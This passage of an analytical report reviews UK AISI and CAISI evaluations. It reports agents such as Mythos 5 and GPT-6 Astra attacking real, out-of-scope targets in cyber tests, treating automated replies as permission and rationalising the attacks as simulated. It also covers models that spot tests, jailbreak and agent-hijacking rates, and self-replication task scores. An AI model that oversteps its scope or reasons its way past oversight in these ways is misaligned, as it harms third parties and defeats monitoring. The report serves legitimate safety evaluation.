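In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The software always sent the same automated reply, which told it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. UK AISI also tested adding one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With that sentence, Astra completed attacks in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of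 50.

UK AISI thought the classifiers would probably have stopped much of this activity if they had been on, but the tests did not measure how much.

The larger difficulty is simulation awareness, when a model notices that its surroundings are fake. Astra sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking, and an attack on people it believed to be imaginary would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But its stated reasons were unreliable. It once called a file fingerprint fake for having 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. Within a single run, it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and in some runs it attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. UK AISI also argued that Astra had exceeded the scope of its task whether or not the target existed. That is right, but it makes the finding more about following instructions than about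 willingness to hurt people.

### Why Mythos 5 kept going

The July incident raised the same question. Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. In August, UK AISI could not say how far the model had understood that it was acting against real people.

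The institute published a follow-up on 23 October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned to the most serious run, at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

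With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. With all 16, it still went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they reasonably found concerning. Evidence that the victim was real made no difference to what the model did, but a plain order usually stopped it.

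Five of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, also attacked in situations where they said, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

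Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", settling on whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use these assistants also keep such files, so the file is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument for the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

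A simpler explanation for that one-sidedness is that most security tests really are simulated, so a model that expected a simulation from the start would make mistakes in the same direction without any pull towards finishing the task. Two findings count against this. As the task went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. It also kept attacking under conditions in which it gave the right answer when asked. The researchers call their evidence about causes relatively indirect, since they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

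If the explanation is right, it matters for anyone who relies on a model's reasoning to catch misconduct. Anthropic had concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct in the UK incident at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents.

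### Simulated rates and observed conduct

For the follow-up, UK AISI also ran its 100 scenarios on eight models. The rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly higher than in September.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
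| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 did far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol both in the simulation and on the live internet in July. The simulation matched the July ranking of the two models more closely than it matched the rates. In July, Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the simulation, it got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs.

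Some of that gap comes from the design. The model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what tends to bring out this behaviour, and every run in the main set was meant to be a hard challenge on which other approaches had already failed. Most of the July runs never reached such a point. Anthropic's own analysis also began with the model already in difficulty. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic replayed the UK incident from a chosen moment in the record, and that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These figures estimate what a model does once it is in a particular kind of difficulty. Nobody has measured how often that happens in ordinary work, so the rates are better for comparing models than for predicting incidents.

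Even comparisons between models need care, because some models notice fabricated results or suspect a test more often than others. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which may have inflated its attack rate. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in less than 10%. But a model that suspects an alignment test tends to behave better, which lowers the rate. Mythos 5 voiced that suspicion in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less. UK AISI could not tell whether they were better aligned or only better at spotting the test.

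The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring either. When it held back, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, not the harm it would do, so the same disposition might lead to attacks if the model were more capable or the target easier.

### What the institute said about its own errors

UK AISI accepted part of the blame for the July incident. In some runs, its faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. These errors cannot fully explain the incident, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs, and its general security alarms picked up the traffic only afterwards.

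UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, whereas Anthropic says a misconfiguration connected its models to the internet in its own incidents. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It had reason to revisit it, because four days before the runs began it had published its findings on cheating, which included attacks on out-of-scope systems.

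UK AISI also had not told the agents what they could not do online. It explained that models with alignment training had not clearly needed such instructions. Its later experiments suggest that clearer instructions would have lowered the risk in July, since one added sentence did much to restrain Astra and a direct order often stopped Mythos 5. Such instructions would not have removed the risk, because attacks still occurred in both experiments despite the instruction.

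The institute promised finer control over network access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. By the time of the disclosure, it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, and it agreed to share the incident records with METR for an independent review. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reported that the institute has since run evaluations without internet access.

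UK AISI made another set-up error in a later test of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. The models had no internet access, but the institute gave them more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that were not cut short. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that the models had therefore begun from "a position of assumed compromise".

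## Comparisons with Chinese and open-weight models

The institutes need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but anyone can test an open-weight model once its developer has published the parameters for download. Leading Chinese developers release their models this way. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI has since published these evaluations:

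| Model | Developer | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
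| Kimi K3 (cyber only, with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Well below the newest American models |

NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which tested performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, on almost every benchmark.

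The size of the lead varied a lot. CAISI published these scores in December, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Benchmark (% correct) | GPT-5 or Opus 4, whichever did better | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
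| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 was 30 points or more behind on the cyber tests, 12 points behind on software and only one point behind on MMLU-Pro. It also beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks. A company that has to run a model on its own servers cannot choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the comparison with gpt-oss matters more to it than the headline result.

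CAISI's cost finding covers only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that DeepSeek cost more than "leading" American models, which CAISI had not claimed.

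CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than frontier American models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, so the rates could be, for example, 60% and 5%, or 6% and 0.5%.

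R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. In 2024, UK AISI got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 98% of harmful requests within five attempts. The tests differ, but the results suggest that American developers had strengthened their safeguards and DeepSeek had not.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to iHLS, the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and the pattern held in both English and Chinese.

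Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had enlarged the question set since September and warned that the new scores were not comparable with the earlier ones.

### Eight months or two?

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

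CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are higher by a factor of:

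10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

V4 Pro's results were uneven, which a single ability score does not show. It scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. It scored 14 to 17 points lower on a set of hard security challenges, a test of rewriting programs in another language (PortBench), and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

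The last two of these are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained on them. This probably explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. Some public tests may also be too easy to separate good models, since all the models scored at least 90% in mathematics. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them because V4 Pro did badly on them. However, it ran V4 Pro on only some of the security challenges and used the statistical model to estimate the full score, so one of the three large gaps is less certain.

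CAISI's finding on cost had also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its relative cost across the seven ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. V4 Pro scored 44%, and most of the other gaps between the two Chinese models were within the margins of error. CAISI was therefore right to say only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" the best open-weight model.

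GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's models were in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on it, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. This second test covered only one type of attack and one malicious task.

The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits and had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

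In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with the filters in their public versions, while GLM-5.2 had only its training to make it refuse, as it would if a user ran it privately. This is a fair comparison of what users get, but it does not show how well each developer trained its model to refuse. GLM-5.2's refusals also give limited protection, because a user with the weights can remove them. CAISI tested only the unmodified model, so it called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

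### How UK AISI estimates the gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI found the closed frontier model with the most similar score and compared release dates:

lag = release date of open model − release date of matching closed model

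For single challenges, UK AISI used 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. It also tested models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

| Model | Tester | What the test covered | Months behind |
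|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Single cyber challenges | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Single cyber challenges | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |

V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones does not fit the headline range. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier cyber model even at release. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them, but the long attacks they test are closer to what a real attacker does.

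The estimate applies only to cyber because UK AISI tested nothing else, and the institute warned readers not to extend the estimate to other capabilities. CAISI's results support the warning. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but four in cyber, and in mathematics the model scored within about two points of the best American model on every test. Neither institute has published an estimate of the lag in biology, which could be longer or shorter than any of these.

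The evidence that the gap has narrowed is weaker than the evidence for its size. The earlier range comes from internal tests that UK AISI has not published in detail, the newer one is based on two models, and the ranges overlap. UK AISI had already put the gap at four to eight months in its December 2025 trend report, based on outside data. In June 2026 a senior official, Andrew Strait, put it at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

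UK AISI presented the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But the calculation shows how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now reached, and does not predict when open models will match today's best. UK AISI said this limit applies to the large jumps it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

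### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

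Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. It did not explain why the score changed, but K3 leads GLM-5.2 with either score. In the earlier results, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, so K3 was not far behind models that had been on the market for months, although scores from separate reports are only roughly comparable.

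On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. An attacker who can retry many times needs only one success, so defenders may have less time than the five-month lag suggests.

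K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had initial access, the same conclusion UK AISI had reached about Mythos Preview.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might explain K3's weakness on the hardest exploits. This is speculation, since the joint tests did not examine how Moonshot AI trained K3.

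### Choices that affect the result

V4 Pro's cost advantage depends heavily on which model it is compared with. UK AISI and CAISI both measured what V4 Pro costs to use, counting only tasks that both compared models could solve. UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, its closest match on single cyber challenges, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar in both performance and price per token, and found that V4 Pro had a modest cost advantage on most tests. A buyer who already uses a small, cheap American model would save little by switching.

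These comparisons also depend on how well the testers elicit each model's abilities. CAISI ran its agent tests on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with the same general-purpose agent and fixed token budgets, but it tried to avoid handicapping the Chinese models. It reproduced some of the developers' scores to check its set-up and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised mathematics scores by 5–10%. UK AISI said that its lack of tuning probably led it to underestimate open models slightly, so their true lag may be a little shorter than it estimated.

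The tests also come too late to prevent a release. When UK AISI found problems in an unreleased Claude model, Anthropic could still change it, but a developer cannot recall copies of weights it has already published. CAISI has become faster, taking 36 days to publish on Kimi K2 Thinking, 22 to complete its work on GLM-5.2 and seven to publish on K3. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The K3 evaluation shows the drawback of hurrying, because its overall cyber estimate rests on a single benchmark.

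The 2025 evaluation included measures of both censorship and danger, although they concern different harms. A model that repeats party narratives may mislead its users, but that does not show whether it can help someone attack a network. CAISI's question set also covered only Chinese government narratives, so it could not detect a slant towards any other government. The 2026 evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 report no censorship scores.

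Measures of biological danger are also limited. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The think tank's report cites a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, against a human average of 22.6%. That test comes closer to measuring danger, though it covers knowledge and not laboratory skill.

### Objections, and the case for the work

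The government's presentation of the first evaluation gives the strongest grounds for suspicion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was trailing far behind. The evaluation also called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The cyber scores support Lutnick's claim far better than the knowledge scores do. A body that must both serve American industry and judge its competitors has an obvious conflict of interest.

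Chinese commentators have objected to American risk assessments more broadly. The introduction to the translated think-tank report on Huxiu called the report a product of adversarial thinking and said that such threats ultimately serve to lobby the state to suppress China. This criticism was not about CAISI's tests or their scores.

CAISI's later results are some evidence that it isn't biased against Chinese models. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the American model it was compared with, and that GLM-5.2 was unusually hard to hijack. Outsiders can check part of this work because the weights and many of the benchmarks are public.

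Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, doubts that better measurements will settle the policy argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that evaluations have consistently shown China behind, yet people in Washington keep describing it as catching up because they rely more on perceived threats than on benchmarks. If she is right, an estimated lag of eight months will reassure few people, though one of four months may alarm many.

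Testing these models is useful whichever country leads. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. Users need to know how easily an attacker can hijack the models, and developers do not always test for this. Z.ai published no results on agent security, safeguards or cyber capability for GLM-5.2.

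The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. CAISI has tested for some of these differences, including in hijacking and censorship. But UK AISI simulated unsanctioned attacks only with OpenAI and Anthropic models, and none of the evaluations of Chinese models reports a comparable test of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to cause harm.

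## What the UK trend reports show

A four-month lag between open and closed models matters more when the closed models are improving quickly. UK AISI's main attempt to measure that speed is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems are developing. The results come from two years of tests on more than 30 models.

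### How UK AISI pooled the results

UK AISI did not name any model or company in its results. Most charts place each model at its release date, and some mark whether it has open weights or reasons step by step before answering. A line tracks the best score so far, so it stays flat when a new model scores lower. Unless a caption says otherwise, each model attempted each task ten times, and its score is its average success rate.

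This average is a stricter measure than the count of solved tasks in the 2024 joint reports, which appear to have counted a task as solved after a single success. UK AISI reports that the average on apprentice-level cyber tasks first exceeded 20% in the last quarter of 2024. The joint reports from that quarter gave the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36% and then 46% at apprentice level. A change in the set of tasks may also explain some of the difference.

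| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | 42% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Expert time to jailbreak a model on biological misuse | 10 minutes (one model) | Over 7 hours (a model released six months later) |

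### Security and software tasks

The 50% in the table is an average for the best models in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter, a model completed an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience, for the first time. A first completion may be one success in ten attempts, so it doesn't show that a model can do such tasks reliably. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges.

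In 2024, UK AISI equated the apprentice level with one to three years of experience, but its 2025 summary of milestones gives less than one year. If the tasks also became easier, part of the rise would come from the change in definition.

Models did worse on tasks with several stages. UK AISI published results for the first three of the nine flags in one of its cyber ranges, and tested each flag separately. Success rates were still low on the second and third, which the institute rated apprentice level.

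UK AISI sorted software tasks by how long experts thought a person would need. The 42% figure covers all tasks over an hour, so a 70-minute task and a six-hour task could be in the same group. The result shows that models had become useful on tasks of about an hour, but it doesn't show how much longer a task they could complete.

### Chemistry and biology

UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject. Its experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat them in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter of that year. The best biology score later exceeded the experts' by about 60%, which is a relative figure:

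0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 0.61

The best model still missed more than a third of the available marks. The expert group included people UK AISI considered equivalent to PhD holders, such as those with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Policy specialists may know less about laboratory work than practising biologists, which would make the expert baseline easier to beat.

Models gained more on troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored about 83%. In the second quarter of 2025, a model also beat experts in two of three tests of giving advice based on photographs of laboratory work.

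UK AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. Language models graded these on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and UK AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. The models were weaker at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but failed to join them in the right order.

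The report also includes an uplift result, which the 2024 joint reports lacked. Non-experts tried to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are different from probability:

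odds = p / (1 − p)

If 10% of the internet group succeeded, their odds of success were 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the other group odds of 0.52, or a success rate of about 34%, which is 3.4 times as high. If half the internet group succeeded, the same ratio gives the other group a success rate of about 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high. UK AISI published the ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

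Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to succeed, which would be about right only if success was rare in both groups. It also wrote that UK AISI had tested this ability in a wet lab, but the laboratory checks UK AISI describes were on selected protocols written by models.

UK AISI also studied novices in the laboratory. It wrote that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This finding is the closest to real-world harm, but it has the least published support. UK AISI gave no numbers and described no comparison group, and the novices who used the model more may simply have been more persistent.

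### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down. UK AISI tests for the skills needed for self-copying with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks such as passing the identity checks for a financial account or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On the 11 tasks used for the trend, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two closed models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

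The tasks cover four stages, and the best scores in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% for obtaining a model's weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for copying the model onto it and 70% for keeping it running there. If one model had all four scores, and each were its chance of getting through that stage, it would get through the whole sequence about a fifth of the time:

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22

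The real chance was probably much lower. The top scores may belong to different models, the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a model outside the laboratory would also have to avoid detection. UK AISI thought current models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

### The effort needed to break safeguards

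UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, so it measured how long an expert needed to find one. For requests about biological misuse, the expert needed 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI calls this a 40-fold increase.

That claim depends on two models. The 10 minutes also cover only finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven hours include developing a new attack, so part of the difference is work that someone else had already done. The second model was probably still better defended, because its attacker needed a new and complex method and had a slightly lower success rate (89% against 98%).

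Progress was uneven. Jailbreaking one model took five hours for biological requests but 10 minutes for other requests, and jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes. More capable models were also not reliably harder to attack. Using data from a public hacking competition, UK AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how often attacks on them succeeded. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributed strong safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put into them.

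Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, an attack depends more on computing power than on skilled time.

### Persuasion and emotional use

UK AISI also studied how models affect people. In its experiments, models trained with more computing power changed people's political views more. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect than making it bigger, but also tended to make its claims less accurate. In a separate survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. A single survey cannot show whether such use is growing.

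### How UK AISI fits a time horizon

UK AISI's best-known trend is how quickly the cyber time horizon doubles. It follows METR's method, which has four steps:

1. Testers give each task a length, which is the time a human expert needs. UK AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its cyber tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest.
2. The model attempts every task. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens.
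3. Testers fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. In May 2026, UK AISI used 80%.

METR's curve is the same S-shaped function that CAISI used to compare models, with task length in place of difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, doubling a task from 10 to 20 minutes has the same effect as doubling it from one hour to two.

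Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 64 minutes and β = 0.7. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

This model's 50% time horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes. The 80% figure matches UK AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the other numbers are invented.

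The doubling time comes from repeating this for several models. UK AISI uses only models that were the most capable at their release and fits an exponential curve through their horizons. With just two models, released m months apart, the doubling time D is:

D = m / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

If the horizon grows from 16 to 64 minutes in ten months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months. With more models, testers plot the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The doubling time is one divided by the line's slope.

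### Keeping 80% apart from 50%

In the example, the same model has one horizon four times as long as the other. METR's most quoted horizons and the cyber chart in the December 2025 report use a 50% success rate, while UK AISI's May 2026 results use 80%. Comparing UK AISI's 16-minute horizon for Sonnet 4.5 with a 50% horizon from METR makes the model look much weaker at security than at software, but much of the gap comes from the different success rates.

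Doubling times are easier to compare. If β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. UK AISI's November 2025 estimate fits this, at eight months for both success rates. The doubling times would differ if newer models lost reliability on longer tasks more gradually or more sharply than older ones.

### From eight months to less than five

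The December report put the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, meaning that progress was at least that fast. Its other figures are a rough check. The 50% horizon rose from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, about 28 months later:

28 / log₂(60 / 10) ≈ 10.8

The horizon rose from under 10 minutes to over an hour, so its doubling time must be shorter than about 11 months, which is consistent with eight months.

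In February 2026, UK AISI estimated internally that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It published this figure in May. The difference adds up quickly:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one.

UK AISI called the change an acceleration. Some of it probably comes from the choice of period, because the December chart includes models from 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the doubling time even if nothing changes between November and February. UK AISI may also have changed how it set task lengths, since the December chart relied on experts' estimates and the May post also used timed human attempts. Horizons have probably grown faster since late 2024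 than before, but comparing doubling times of eight and 4.7 months may exaggerate the difference.

The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when UK AISI left out one model at a time. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's 80% horizons for software tasks and got 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. METR used a slightly different selection of models, but both series track the leading models of the same period. The similar results show that those models improved quickly at two related skills, but they are weaker evidence about future models.

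### Two models above both trends

In May 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both the trend with an eight-month doubling time and the one with a 4.7-month doubling time. It could not say whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it did not publish a new doubling time.

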